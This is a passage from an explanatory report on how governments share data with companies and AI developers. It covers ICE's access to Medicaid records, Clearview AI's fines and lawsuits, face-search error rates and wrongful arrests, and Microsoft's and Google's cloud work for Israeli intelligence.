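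After the agencies set out their data-sharing policy in writing, the states lost much of the protection they had won. Federal law requires agencies to give DHS information about the identity and location of foreigners when it asks. Judge Chhabria's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2025), issued in December, found no conflict between this law and the privacy rules the states relied on, because most of those rules allow disclosure for law enforcement or where another federal law provides for it, and one did not cover the data ICE had requested. The order let ICE obtain the immigration status, address, phone number, date of birth and Medicaid number of people who were in the country unlawfully, but not medical details or anything about citizens and lawful permanent residents. These limits apply only to records from the 22 states in the lawsuit.

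The order also bars CMS from sharing the permitted data if it can't separate them from the rest, a condition that may matter more than the list. The health research organisation KFF had found that the Medicaid data available to researchers can't be used to pick out people who are in the country unlawfully. If CMS has no better data, it can lawfully share almost no records.

CMS broke the order within days. On 7 January 2026, it sent ICE a file on millions of people, including many in the country legally. Another file, on refugees in Minnesota, included US citizens. According to court filings reported in *ICE shared Medicaid data it wasn't supposed to have with Palantir* (Joffe-Block, 2026), ICE passed the larger file to Palantir. In March, the states asked to find out how DHS and its contractors had used the data. Chhabria paused the sharing in late May, after officials admitted the errors.

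Getting the file back was difficult. In July, the Justice Department disclosed that CMS had mistakenly sent it to ICE again while sharing records from states outside the lawsuit. ICE deleted the new copy and said it had not used it for law enforcement. A day later, a wider search found that half a dozen users still had the January copy, and an ICE official told the court that the agency could not be sure it had found every version. ICE had also sent the file to Palantir over a Microsoft Teams chat. When asked how they knew that contractors had deleted it, officials said they had removed it from the chat, but someone could already have saved a copy. Palantir told NPR that it had deleted the data.

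On 3 September 2026, Chhabria further narrowed what ICE can receive. He ruled that ICE may not have Medicaid data on people with valid visas and told the two sides to work out how to protect others who are in the country lawfully but temporarily, according to Becker's *California judge limits ICE access to Medicaid data*.

Tax records have had stronger protection. Five days after Chhabria's ruling, three federal appeals judges in Washington unanimously upheld a block on an Internal Revenue Service policy of giving taxpayers' addresses to immigration authorities (Bramwell, 2026, *Appeals Court Upholds Block on IRS-ICE Taxpayer Data Sharing Agreement*). The agency had already shared thousands of addresses (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). Congress made tax information confidential unless a specific exception applies,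 while the law on immigrants' whereabouts encourages other agencies to disclose them. ICE may therefore find it easier to get an address from a patient's records than from a tax return.

ICE got leads from these data-sharing arrangements. The health department got nothing obvious in return, and the states that run Medicaid with it say the loss of trust is hurting them. Even if a court orders officials to stop using the records, patients will still know that ICE had them.

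### Opening public data to AI developers

The US Genesis Mission and the UK's National Data Library are meant to make public data useful to many developers rather than to one contractor.

President Trump created the Genesis Mission by executive order in November 2025. Under the order, the Department of Energy is to combine the supercomputers and scientific datasets of its national laboratories on one platform and train models there for research in fields such as energy, materials and biology. Much of this data comes from experiments and simulations rather than personal records, so the main worries are security and who profits.

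The order requires the department to vet outside users of the platform and to apply its rules on classified material, exports, privacy and cybersecurity. In December 2025, the department announced agreements with 24 organisations, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI. These were memoranda of understanding, so a company needs a further agreement before it can use a particular dataset.

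The laboratories get access to models and computing in return. Google DeepMind, for example, offered researchers at all 17 early access to its scientific AI tools. By March 2026, the department had named 26 scientific problems for the mission and offered $293 million to research teams.

The executive order left open who would own the resulting models and told the department to write policies on ownership, licensing and trade secrets. Laboratories often work with companies under cooperative research and development agreements, which usually let a company own what its staff invent while the government keeps a free licence to use it. The two sides can keep some results confidential for up to five years. These rules work better for an invention such as a new battery material than for a trained model. A licence to use an invention does not necessarily give the government a copy of the weights,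 so a laboratory could help to train a model and later have to pay to run it. If the department wants to keep the value of its data, it needs an agreement before training starts that gives it the weights or the right to use them.

Britain's National Data Library is at an earlier stage. The Labour Party promised it before the 2024 election, and the government's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 proposed that it start with at least five valuable public datasets for researchers and AI companies. A year later, the government was still testing the idea in pilot projects, including work to make Met Office weather data and National Archives legal records easier for AI systems to use. Patient records are due to go through a separate Health Data Research Service. The government and the Wellcome Trust, a medical charity, have promised it up to £600 million.

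The terms of access depend on how sensitive the data are. Departments publish much of their non-personal data under the Open Government Licence, which lets anyone copy the data, sell them or train a model on them if they name the source. The licence is free and perpetual, so a department can stop publishing new data but can't recall what companies have already copied. It also has no claim on their models. The public gains only indirectly, through better products or higher tax revenue. But no company gets the kind of exclusive advantage that was one of the objections to the Chinese police contracts.

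British public bodies usually let approved researchers analyse sensitive records, with names removed, inside a secure computer system. The records stay there, and staff check the results before researchers take them out. This works well for a table of averages, but a trained model is much harder to check because it may retain details of individual records. Keeping the model inside the secure system would protect patients and let the public body withdraw access later, but few companies would pay much to develop a product they can't take out.

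## How do face images move between governments and private companies?

Face images are harder to secure than hospital records because people show their faces in the street and post them online. Governments hold mugshots, visa photographs and camera footage. Companies have used such images to test or build commercial software, as the Chinese police contractors did, and they sell the resulting search tools to governments. Clearview AI sells police a tool for searching billions of photographs that the company copied from the internet.

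### How a face search works

One-to-many face search compares one face with every face in a database to find possible matches. The software first detects the face in a photograph and usually crops and straightens it. A neural network then converts the face into a list of numbers called a template. The network is trained to produce similar templates from different photographs of the same person. The system compares the new template with the stored template for each face in the database, gives each pair a similarity score and ranks the results.

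The operator can set a threshold, a score below which the system ignores a match. In an example from slides by Grother, of the US standards institute NIST, the best candidate scores 3.142, the second 2.998 and the third 1.626. With a threshold of 3.0, the system returns only the first. Without a threshold, an investigator gets a list of eight candidates and has to decide whether any is the right person.

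NIST's test for police investigations uses no threshold and assumes that a human expert will check the list of candidates, according to Neurotechnology's *FRVT 1:N Identification*. A search without a threshold returns candidates even if the person isn't in the database, and the expert then has to reject them all.

### Small error rates in large databases

In NIST results from July 2024, an algorithm from the Japanese company NEC missed 0.15% of the people it should have found, according to ID Tech Wire's *NIST’s Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* (2024). At the threshold used, one in 1,000 searches for someone outside the database produced a false match. The best systems may have improved since then. In August 2026, the French company IDEMIA reported that it had placed first in NIST's mugshot searches, including one of a database of 12 million people, according to ID Tech Wire's *IDEMIA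 reports top placements in latest NIST face recognition tests* (2026).

Facial recognition makes more errors with poor photographs. In 2022 results on NEC's *NIST Validation* page, the company's algorithm missed 0.17% of people in mugshots but 1.2% in webcam images. A photograph taken on a dark street could be even harder to match.

The following numbers are an illustration, not a measurement. Suppose that software wrongly matches two different people once in every million comparisons. That is the default setting in NIST's one-to-one tests, which check whether two photographs show the same person, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. It works well at a passport gate, where the software makes a single comparison. But a search makes one comparison for every face in the database, so:

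expected false matches = faces in the database × false match rate

At a false match rate of one in a million, about one search in 100 of a database of 10,000 faces gives a false match. Each search gives about 12 false matches in a database of 12 million faces, and about 250 in a database of 250 million. For only one false match per 1,000 searches of 12 million faces, the rate would have to be about one in 12 billion. Operators can lower the rate by raising the similarity score required for a match, but the system then misses more of the people it should find. These figures are simplified, because larger databases contain more people who look alike, as NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) notes.

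The number of false alerts also depends on how many people officers scan. Suppose they scan 100,000 people, 100 of whom are in a database of wanted suspects. At the error rates NEC achieved in 2024, the system finds nearly all 100 suspects and wrongly flags about 100 other people, so about half of its alerts are wrong. If only ten of the people scanned are suspects, about ten in every eleven alerts are wrong, even though the software is just as accurate.

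Some groups face an above-average risk of false matches. In 2019 NIST published tests of nearly 200 algorithms for differences between demographic groups. In one-to-one comparisons, many made false matches 10 to 100 times as often for Asian and African American faces as for white ones. In one-to-many searches, false matches were most common for African American women, although some of the more accurate algorithms showed little difference.

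### Government photographs in commercial products

NIST can test at this scale because other agencies give it their photographs. *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 2* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019) used 26.6 million portraits, mostly mugshots, of 12.3 million people. The demographic tests used 18 million images from the FBI, the State Department and DHS. The American supplier ROC describes another test, in which algorithms match visa application photographs against pictures taken at the border.

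Companies send their software to NIST, which runs it on these photographs on its own computers and publishes the error rates. The companies don't receive the photographs, but they learn where their software fails and can advertise a high ranking, as NEC, IDEMIA and ROC all do. This approach solves part of the problem that sensitive health records pose, because the company gets test results rather than a model trained on the records.

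The people photographed have no say in this use of their images. NIST's research protections office decided that the tests were not human subjects research, according to NIST (2021), so the federal consent rules for such research did not apply. NIST has also given developers a few smaller collections to keep, including mugshots of people who had since died.

IBM's work with the New York police was closer to the Chinese arrangement. The Intercept reported in 2018 that IBM had used footage from the city's police cameras to develop software that searches video for people by features such as hair colour and skin colour. The software did not identify people by their faces. The police said they had only tested the skin colour feature and had stopped using IBM's program in 2016. By then, IBM had used the footage to develop a product it could sell to other forces.

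Official photographs can also reach companies through the open web. Many American police forces publish mugshots, which commercial websites copy, and Clearview lists mugshot websites among its sources.

### Clearview AI's search engine

Clearview's software copies photographs from public websites, including social media, and makes a template of each face. A customer who uploads a picture of a stranger gets back other pictures of that person, with links to the pages where they appeared. Those pages may reveal the person's name, friends, politics or religion, according to *In re Clearview AI* (Hamilton, 2026), a federal appeals court opinion. The company claims to have more than 60 billion photographs, according to the Austrian privacy group noyb. With each search, the police also give Clearview a picture of someone who interests them.

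The New York Times revealed Clearview's business in January 2020. Clearview had offered free trials to individual officers, who could start using the tool before their department decided whether to buy it. The company told the newspaper that more than 600 law enforcement agencies had started using it within a year. According to noyb, companies including Walmart and Bank of America also used Clearview. The plaintiffs in an American lawsuit allege that Clearview also gave access to political allies, including members of Congress.

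### The European and British penalties

European regulators found that Clearview had no legal basis for collecting people's biometric data. The Dutch authority also found that the company had ignored two people who asked to see their data and had failed to appoint a representative in the European Union, according to *Dutch Supervisory Authority imposes a fine on Clearview*, a notice from the European Data Protection Board, which coordinates the EU's data protection regulators.

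| Country | Penalty | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | €20 million (2022) | Unpaid |
| Greece | €20 million (2022) | Unpaid; consular staff could not deliver the notice |
| France | €20 million (2022), and €5.2 million for not complying (2023) | Unpaid |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million (2024), and more than €5 million if violations continued | Unpaid |
| Britain | £7.5 million (2022) | Under appeal |

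Clearview had not paid any of the EU fines by April 2025, according to *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025), an investigation by the Greek newsroom Solomon. Six months later, noyb reported that the company was still ignoring the regulators. Clearview has no offices or assets in the EU for regulators to seize, and no treaty requires American courts to collect an EU regulator's fine. A Greek official told Solomon that the authority had never expected to get the money and had chosen the largest possible fine to "name and shame" the company.

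Clearview argues that EU law doesn't apply to it because it has no office or customers in the EU. Its former chief executive, Hoan Ton-That, said it couldn't delete French residents' data because a photograph doesn't show where a person lives or what passport they hold. That is a reasonable objection to deleting all French residents' data at once, but not to deleting the data of people who ask. Clearview could find their photographs with its search engine, and it already runs an opt-out programme for residents of Illinois.

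Regulators have had more leverage over Clearview's customers than over the company itself. Sweden's data protection authority fined the Swedish police in 2021 for using Clearview, and the Dutch authority has warned organisations that using it is illegal, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch DPA fines US-based facial recognition company for GDPR breach*. These measures can keep Clearview out of the European market, but they don't remove Europeans from its database. In October 2025, noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria to put pressure on Clearview's managers. If prosecutors take up the case and win, the managers could face prison, particularly if they travel to Europe.

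Britain is the only one of these countries where Clearview has contested its fine in court. In 2023 a tribunal ruled that the data protection regulator, the ICO, had no jurisdiction over the company. The Upper Tribunal reversed that ruling in October 2025. It held that Clearview's work was related to monitoring the behaviour of people in Britain and that serving foreign police forces did not put the company outside British law, according to the ICO's *UK Upper Tribunal hands down judgment on Clearview AI Inc* (2025).

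Clearview then went to the Court of Appeal, which heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) lists the three questions before the court, as described by Privacy International, a charity that supports the regulator. The first is whether Clearview itself monitors people's behaviour. If it doesn't, the second is whether its work is closely enough related to monitoring by its customers. If so, the third is whether the company escapes British law because those customers are foreign states. Privacy International argues that only a state can claim that protection, not a private company that sells to one.

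The last question matters beyond face recognition, since many companies in this field sell to foreign governments. Clearview argues that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*). Public reports showed no judgment by early December. Even if the ICO wins, the case goes back to the lower tribunal, which will decide whether the fine was justified. The ICO can't collect the fine until the appeals end, and it may then face the same difficulty as its European counterparts.

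### Why Illinois law had more effect

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires companies to get consent before they collect someone's face template. People can sue a company without waiting for a regulator. They can claim $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each reckless or intentional one, plus legal costs, and a judge can order the company to stop. The state's supreme court ruled in 2019 that they don't have to prove any harm beyond the violation itself. This removes an obstacle faced by the British patients who sued DeepMind, whose case failed largely because not all of them could show a more than trivial intrusion.

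The American Civil Liberties Union sued Clearview under this law and reached a settlement in May 2022. The settlement permanently bars the company from giving private parties access to its database unless it complies with the Illinois act. It also required the opt-out programme and barred sales to police in Illinois for five years. By then, Clearview had stopped serving private companies anywhere in the country, except for contractors working for its government customers.

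Clearview had good reason to settle. If its database held a million Illinois residents, the minimum damages would be $1 billion, even with damages limited to one payment per person. The company was worth about $225 million in January 2024. A federal appeals court confirmed in April 2026 that the one-payment limit applies to pending cases, according to Sidley's *Seventh Circuit Limits Potential Damages Under BIPA, Holds 2024 Amendment Applies Retroactively* (2026). American courts can also enforce a judgment against Clearview's assets because its headquarters are in New York. The EU fines were also large, but Clearview could ignore them without losing any assets.

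After the change, Clearview still copies photographs and sells searches to government agencies, which had become its main market. The Illinois act also exempts contractors while they work for the state's agencies.

A separate class action, which combined lawsuits from several states, has so far won nothing for the people in the database. Clearview couldn't afford a large cash payment, so the lawyers negotiated a payment worth 23% of the company, or about $52 million at the 2024 valuation. Clearview would have to pay if it was sold or listed on a stock exchange. A court-appointed official could instead sell the stake or demand 17% of the company's revenue since the settlement's approval. Illinois residents would get ten shares of the payment each, residents of California, New York and Virginia five, and everyone else one.

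A district court approved the Clearview AI settlement in March 2025. Two class members appealed because they would profit from the growth of a business whose conduct they wanted to stop. A group of states supported them and argued that the settlement should at least let anyone in the country opt out, according to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025).

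The appeals court threw out the approval of the settlement on 13 July 2026 because nobody in the negotiations had represented only the people who were to get one share. The court accepted the payment in equity and the lack of limits on Clearview's business, because the nationwide claims were weak and a trial might have bankrupted the company. It left the wider questions about face search to Congress and the states. The two sides can now negotiate again, and a new deal may look much like the old one.

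Federal agencies continue to buy access to Clearview. In September 2025, ICE signed a $3.75 million contract with the company, which 404 Media reported was for cases of child sexual exploitation and assaults on officers. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) bought a year's access for $225,000 in early 2026, according to Wired.

### Crimes solved and people wrongly arrested

Police value these searches because they can help identify a suspect when detectives have shown a photograph to colleagues or published it and nobody has recognised the face. An assistant police chief in Miami told the BBC in 2023 that his force used Clearview about 450 times a year and that it had helped solve several murders.

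Clearview can help defendants too. Andrew Conlyn, a Florida man, was charged with vehicular homicide after a crash in which he said he had been the passenger. His lawyer used Clearview to find the passer-by who had pulled him from the car. The passer-by confirmed that Conlyn had been in the passenger seat, and prosecutors dropped the case.

These accounts show that face search can solve cases, but not how often it does. To show that, a police force would have to publish how many searches it ran, how many led to the right person, and how many of those cases its detectives would have solved anyway. Police usually publish only the number of searches or a few successes.

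The count of known wrongful arrests is also incomplete, because police do not always tell defendants that a face search led to their arrest. By January 2025, the Washington Post had found at least eight such arrests in the United States. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in front of his family in January 2020, after software matched his old driving licence photograph to a blurred image of a shoplifter. In November 2022, police in Georgia arrested Randal Reid for thefts in Louisiana, a state he said he had never visited. He spent almost a week in jail. The New York Times traced the mistake to a Clearview search.

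Human checks can fail because the search picks out people who look like the suspect. In Williams's case, the police put his picture in a photo line-up, and a security contractor who had only watched the shop's video chose him. This was weak confirmation of the match because, like the software's result, it was based largely on the two faces looking similar. Location records or a fingerprint would have been independent evidence.

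In 2024 Detroit paid Williams $300,000 and changed its rules. Its officers may no longer arrest someone based only on a face search or on a line-up that follows directly from one. This rule addresses the cause of the error and does little to hinder police when they have other evidence.

### Mobile Fortify

Immigration agents work under looser rules. Mobile Fortify is a phone app that lets ICE and CBP officers photograph someone they meet and search for the face in several government databases. Agents used it throughout a large operation in Minnesota in early 2026, according to *Black Migrants Bear Brunt of ICE's Facial Recognition Push* (Gurmu, Opoti and Mohamed, 2026).

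The DHS inventory of AI systems lists NEC as the app's supplier and May 2025 as the date of its first use. The app uses NEC's software to match faces against images that the government supplies. 404 Media has reported that these include visa photographs and pictures that CBP takes of travellers at the border. The app can therefore identify many US citizens who have never been arrested, using images that they gave the government in order to travel.

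According to an internal document obtained by 404 Media, people can't refuse a scan, and DHS keeps the new photographs for 15 years, even those of citizens. Each stop may therefore add to the government's stock of face images.

DHS has not published an error rate for the app in the field. The rate can't be inferred from NEC's excellent results on mugshots in NIST's tests, because agents photograph people outdoors who may be moving or looking away. In an Oregon case that 404 Media reported in January 2026, agents scanned a detained woman twice and the app gave two different names, both wrong. Illinois and Chicago, which sued DHS that month over its enforcement tactics, put the number of scans at more than 100,000. At that scale, even one false match per 1,000 searches would mean about 100 people misidentified.

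The consequences depend on how much weight agents give to a match. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said that ICE had told him it treated a match as a "definitive" finding of a person's immigration status, and that officers could disregard a birth certificate. If agents follow that policy, a match can override independent evidence, which is the reverse of what Detroit now requires. An error can also cause harm much faster, because the agent can detain the person on the spot.

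Scans may affect people whom agents don't detain. In July 2026, three people who had observed immigration raids sued DHS, saying it had illegally recorded them and then removed them from its trusted traveller programmes, according to Raw Story's *Trump DHS accused of scanning peaceful protesters' faces* (2026). In February, the department's inspector general had opened an audit of how DHS handles biometric data.

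ICE plans to extend this kind of search before any court or auditor has established how reliable it is. Cox (2026) reported in *ICE’s Plan to Let Cops Around the Country Scan Faces* that the agency wants to give local police an app that checks a person's immigration status from their face. The plan covers more than 1,200 departments in 32 states and a database with 250 million entries, according to Raw Story's *Unearthed docs show ICE plans to arm police with 'flawed' facial recognition* (2026). The Illinois settlement with Clearview would not restrict the plan, because the government would be searching its own photographs.

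## Can a cloud company see or stop what a government does on its servers?

Governments that search their own records often keep them on a company's computers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google rent out storage, computing power and ready-made AI services such as transcription and translation. Each company has rules on how customers may use these services, but it can enforce them only if it learns of a violation and its contract lets it act.

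### What the provider sees

A cloud provider needs some information about its customers to bill them. Its records show who holds an account, which services the customer uses, in which data centre, and how much data the customer stores. For example, AP News' *Microsoft reduces Israel's access to cloud and AI products* (2025) reports that internal Microsoft data linked several cloud subscriptions to an Israeli intelligence unit. Engineers who help a customer build a system may learn much more.

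The customer's files are harder to inspect because providers normally encrypt stored data, which makes it unreadable without a key. If the provider holds the key, only its promises and internal controls prevent it from reading the files. If the customer keeps the key on its own equipment, the provider can't read the stored files. But software that transcribes a phone call generally needs readable audio, so the provider's machines may process the call even if no employee listens to it. When a provider says it can't see its customers' content, it may mean that it has no key or only that it has promised not to look.

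A sovereign cloud keeps data in the customer's country, under that country's law, and often relies on local staff with security clearances. Those employees may know things they can't legally tell the company's headquarters. With a classified cloud, even basic usage records may never reach the provider's ordinary systems, much as Anthropic can't see how the Pentagon uses Claude.

A provider also can't see what customers do with its software on their own servers, or what they do in a rival's cloud. Microsoft (2025) acknowledged both limits when it reported on its work for the Israeli military.

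### The archive of Palestinian phone calls

On 6 August 2025, the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's military eavesdropping agency, was storing Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, Microsoft's cloud. The unit's own servers could hold the calls of tens of thousands of suspects, according to +972 Magazine's *Microsoft storing Israeli intelligence trove used to attack Palestinians*, but its commander, Yossi Sariel, wanted to keep everyone's calls. In late 2021 he met Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, and won support for a separate area of Azure with extra security. The system began operating in 2022 and stored millions of calls a day from Gaza and the West Bank, according to The Guardian's *‘A million calls an hour’* (2025).

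The reporters relied on leaked Microsoft documents and 11 sources from the company and Israeli intelligence. Three sources from the unit said the archive had helped officers prepare airstrikes in Gaza. One said that before a strike in a crowded area, officers would examine calls made by people near the target. Others said the unit searched the archive for a pretext when it wanted to arrest someone. Several sources also said the system had saved Israeli lives by revealing planned attacks. Leaked files support the claims about storage, but these accounts of how the unit used the calls come from anonymous officers.

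The files indicated that 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data were on Microsoft's servers in the Netherlands by July 2025, with a smaller amount in Ireland. The Guardian equated this with about 200 million hours of audio. That figure is a conversion from storage size, at roughly 58 megabytes per hour, not a count of recordings. Some of the data may have belonged to other military units, and a bill for storing the same volume of drone video or backups would have looked much the same.

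Microsoft said that Nadella had joined only the last ten minutes of the meeting, that nobody had discussed what the data contained, and that its work with the unit concerned cybersecurity. The company's records of the meeting partly support this, since they mention only "sensitive workloads". But other documents suggest that Microsoft engineers knew the data would include raw intelligence and audio files. Engineers also had instructions not to mention the unit by name. The Guardian has also alleged that Microsoft gave Israeli intelligence units about 19,000 hours of engineering support during the war, according to *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026), an analysis from the Institute for Human Rights and Business.

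The Israeli military said that its agreements with companies were legally supervised and that it followed international law. After publication, it said that Microsoft had never worked with it on storing or processing data. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's statement three months earlier that it sold cloud and AI services, including translation, to Israel's defence ministry.

### What Microsoft's first review missed

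Microsoft had already investigated its work for the ministry after earlier press reports and employee complaints. In May 2025, it said that it and an outside firm had interviewed dozens of employees and reviewed documents. It said they had found "no evidence to date" that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza, or that the ministry had broken Microsoft's terms of service.

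The limits that Microsoft acknowledged don't explain this result, because the calls were reportedly on its own servers. A likelier explanation is that the review relied on employees who didn't share all they knew. According to Arab News' *Microsoft investigates ties with IDF after investigation reveals mass surveillance program*, the finding is understood to have been based on assurances from staff in Israel. The Guardian reported that senior executives later worried that some of those employees had concealed what they knew about Unit 8200. Some of the employees were veterans of the unit. Microsoft has not publicly confirmed that anyone concealed information, and employees with Israeli security clearances may have believed they couldn't talk freely.

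Business records were also poor evidence for answering the question, because they can't show whether a translated phone call led to an airstrike. They are useful for checking whether a particular customer is storing a very large amount of data in the Netherlands, and the newspaper's report had given Microsoft a specific reason to check.

On 15 August 2025, Microsoft announced another review, by the law firm Covington & Burling with help from technical consultants. The investigators read financial statements, internal documents, emails and messages, but did not open the ministry's files. According to *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* (Smith, 2025), they found evidence for parts of the Guardian's report, including the ministry's use of Dutch storage and AI services. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information that the company could not access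 because of its privacy commitments.

On 25 September, Smith announced that Microsoft had disabled some of the ministry's subscriptions, including specific cloud storage and AI services. Microsoft did not claim to have proved what the files contained. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation and Follow Up* says the company gave the ministry a chance to show that its use of the services complied with the rules. A provider can therefore act on strong circumstantial evidence without reading a customer's files, unless its contract requires stronger proof.

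Microsoft did not publish a list of the services it had switched off. SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft blocks Israeli military’s access to some cloud services* (2025) reports that campaigners complained the company had cut off only "a small subset of services" to one unit. Microsoft's cybersecurity work for Israel continued, as did many of the ministry's other agreements, such as its licences for Windows and Office.

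### Where the data went

By then, Unit 8200 had apparently moved the archive out of the Netherlands. It did so within days of the August report and planned to transfer the data to Amazon's cloud, according to *Microsoft terminates Israeli military's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance* (Davies and Abraham, 2025). The Dutch data centre had held up to 8,000 terabytes of the data, according to Ynetnews' *Microsoft cuts IDF access to cloud system over surveillance program, report says*. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military answered the Guardian's questions about the move, so the claim about Amazon rests on unnamed sources.

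Seven weeks passed between the article and the cut-off. Microsoft could have suspended the storage while it investigated, but that would have meant cutting off a military customer in wartime based on a newspaper story. Freezing the data so that the unit couldn't remove it would have been even more drastic.

Berger's *Microsoft's Crackdown on Unit 8200 Reveals Tech's Intermediary Role* (2025) recounts that Israeli military officials told local media they had backed up the data and lost no operational capability, though they had an obvious interest in saying so. Israel Hayom's *Microsoft cuts Unit 8200 off its cloud and AI services* (2025) predicted that intelligence analysis would temporarily become less efficient, because the unit would lose Azure's processing and AI models as well as its storage. But it also reported that analysts thought the change was unlikely to paralyse the unit's work.

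### Microsoft's changes in 2026

Alon Haimovich, the general manager of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary, left in May 2026, and several managers in its governance division reportedly left too. Microsoft put the subsidiary under its French office. The Decoder's *Microsoft tightens rules for conflict zones after investigation into Israel's military use* (2026) cites a report in the Israeli business newspaper Globes that Microsoft had examined whether the subsidiary was open with headquarters about the ministry's use of its systems. IHRB reports that the use of European servers particularly alarmed Microsoft because it created a legal risk under EU law.

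That month, rights organisations including the EFF, an American digital rights group, asked Microsoft to publish its findings. The company released a summary in June. In it, Microsoft said Covington's factual findings had not changed since September, but didn't mention the departures in Israel or describe what the ministry had stored.

In the summary, Microsoft promised closer checks before it signs national security contracts and new checks when circumstances change, such as when a war starts. It will also review how it manages employees' security clearances in some countries. Staff can now report concerns anonymously, and the company is improving its training on acceptable use. These measures address the most likely cause of the failure, that people in the company knew things headquarters didn't, but they still leave Microsoft to judge its own conduct. In December 2025, shareholders had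 rejected a proposal to assess how well its human rights checks work, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance* (2026).

Outside groups have turned to European regulators. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties complained to Ireland's data protection authority about the phone calls, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Data protection complaint filed against Microsoft in Ireland*. On 7 December 2026, two campaign groups asked the Dutch authority to investigate Microsoft's support for Al Munasseq, an app that Palestinians must use to request Israeli permits to work, travel for medical care or visit family. They say a whistleblower's technical logs show Microsoft servers in the Netherlands handling the app's security and login functions, according to Anadolu's *Rights groups accuse Microsoft of facilitating Israeli ‘apartheid’ via military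 permit app*. The same day, a coalition of legal groups sent Microsoft a second warning that its remaining contracts may contribute to violations of international law, according to Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft’s Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026).

### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon provide cloud and AI services to Israeli government agencies, including the military, under Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract they signed in 2021. The contract runs for an initial seven years, and Israel can extend it to as many as 23, according to an internal document described in The Intercept's *Google Worried It Couldn’t Control How Israel Uses Project Nimbus, Files Reveal* (2025).

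The parties have not published the contract. Most of what outsiders know about its terms comes from Israeli finance ministry documents that the Guardian obtained, including a final version of the contract. The Wire's *No restrictions and a secret wink*, a reprint of +972 Magazine's account, describes them in detail. The table separates those reports from what the parties have said publicly.

| Issue | Public statements | Leaked documents |
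|---|---|---|
| Rules on use | Google says its terms of service and acceptable use policy apply; the finance ministry says the amended terms are confidential | Israel may use any service unless it breaks Israeli law, infringes copyright or resells the technology |
| Suspending service | A finance ministry lawyer said in 2021 that the tender did not allow the companies to end it | The companies may not restrict Israel's use even if it breaks their terms, and would face a lawsuit and heavy penalties |
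| Military work | Google says the contract is not aimed at highly sensitive, classified or military work relevant to weapons or intelligence | Unclassified work for the defence ministry and the security agency Shin Bet is included; a separate contract covers classified work |
| Foreign demands for data | Both companies deny evading their legal duties; the ministry denies making them break the law | The companies must secretly alert Israel when a court forbids them to disclose that they have handed over its data |

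The alert is a payment based on the telephone dialling code of the country that received the data. If Google gave data to American authorities and couldn't say so, it would pay Israel 1,000 shekels, because the American code is 1. For Italy, whose code is 39, it would pay 3,900. If identifying the country this way would break the court's order, Google would pay 100,000 shekels, which would reveal that a transfer took place but not which country received the data. Former American prosecutors told the Guardian that the payments could violate a duty to keep a subpoena secret. Neither company would say whether it had ever sent one.

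Google knew before it signed the contract that it would have little control. An internal report from early 2021 predicted "very limited visibility" into how Israel would use the software and warned that the company could not restrict what the defence ministry moved to the cloud. Business for Social Responsibility, a consultancy Google hired, recommended withholding AI tools from the Israeli military. The Intercept has reported that Google later made its full range of AI tools available to Israeli state customers, including the defence ministry.

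The documents also describe a "Classified Team" of Israeli employees with security clearances, who would receive information from the government that they could not share with the rest of Google. Through accident or concealment, Microsoft's headquarters apparently lost track of what its Israeli staff knew. Google seems to have agreed in advance to a similar gap between its Israeli staff and the rest of the company. Amazon told the Guardian that it has no visibility into its customers' workloads.

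Employees have protested against Nimbus since 2021. In April 2024, Google workers held sit-ins in New York and in Sunnyvale, California, where they occupied the office of the company's cloud chief, Thomas Kurian. Police arrested nine people. Google kept the contract and dismissed 28 employees the next day and more in the following week, about 50 in all according to the campaign group No Tech for Apartheid. The company said that everyone it dismissed had taken part in disruptive activity, while the group said that some were only bystanders.

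### Why Microsoft could intervene

Protest alone doesn't explain the different outcomes, because Microsoft also faced sit-ins, including one in Smith's office in August 2025, and a dozen of its employees lost their jobs or faced arrest, according to The New Arab's *Microsoft cuts Israeli access to products over Gaza surveillance* (2025). But Microsoft's critics had leaked documents that pointed to a particular unit, service and data centre. The company could check those details against its own records, and its standard terms banned mass surveillance. The Nimbus leaks mostly concern the contract. Even if someone showed what a particular unit stores on Nimbus, the reported terms would allow that use unless it broke Israeli law.

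Google and Amazon run the servers, so they could presumably still switch off an account, but their contract restricts them from doing so and breaking it would be costly. They reportedly won the work over Microsoft partly because they were willing to accept that restriction.

Where data is stored also affects which countries' laws apply to it. In 2022, Israel's justice ministry warned that French and German laws on human rights in supply chains could lead to orders restricting cloud services to Israel. Microsoft had stored the military's data where European law applied, while Google and Amazon built data centres in Israel. Storing data in Israel gives less protection against American courts, which can order American companies to hand over data held abroad. Israel would at least learn of such a handover through the secret payments.

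Berger argues that companies may be a necessary check on surveillance, because courts and internal watchdogs tend to defer to security agencies. He also warns that agencies may stop relying on private suppliers, especially foreign ones, if companies start cutting them off. Microsoft's intervention ended its part in storing the calls and led it to tighten its procedures, but there is no sign that Unit 8200 deleted the archive or recorded fewer calls as a result. Israel's defence ministry seems to be relying less on Microsoft. It reportedly wants a smaller contract when the current one is up for renewal at the end of 2026, and its technology units have already moved much of their cloud work to Amazon and Google.

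## What do AI companies supply to defence and intelligence agencies?

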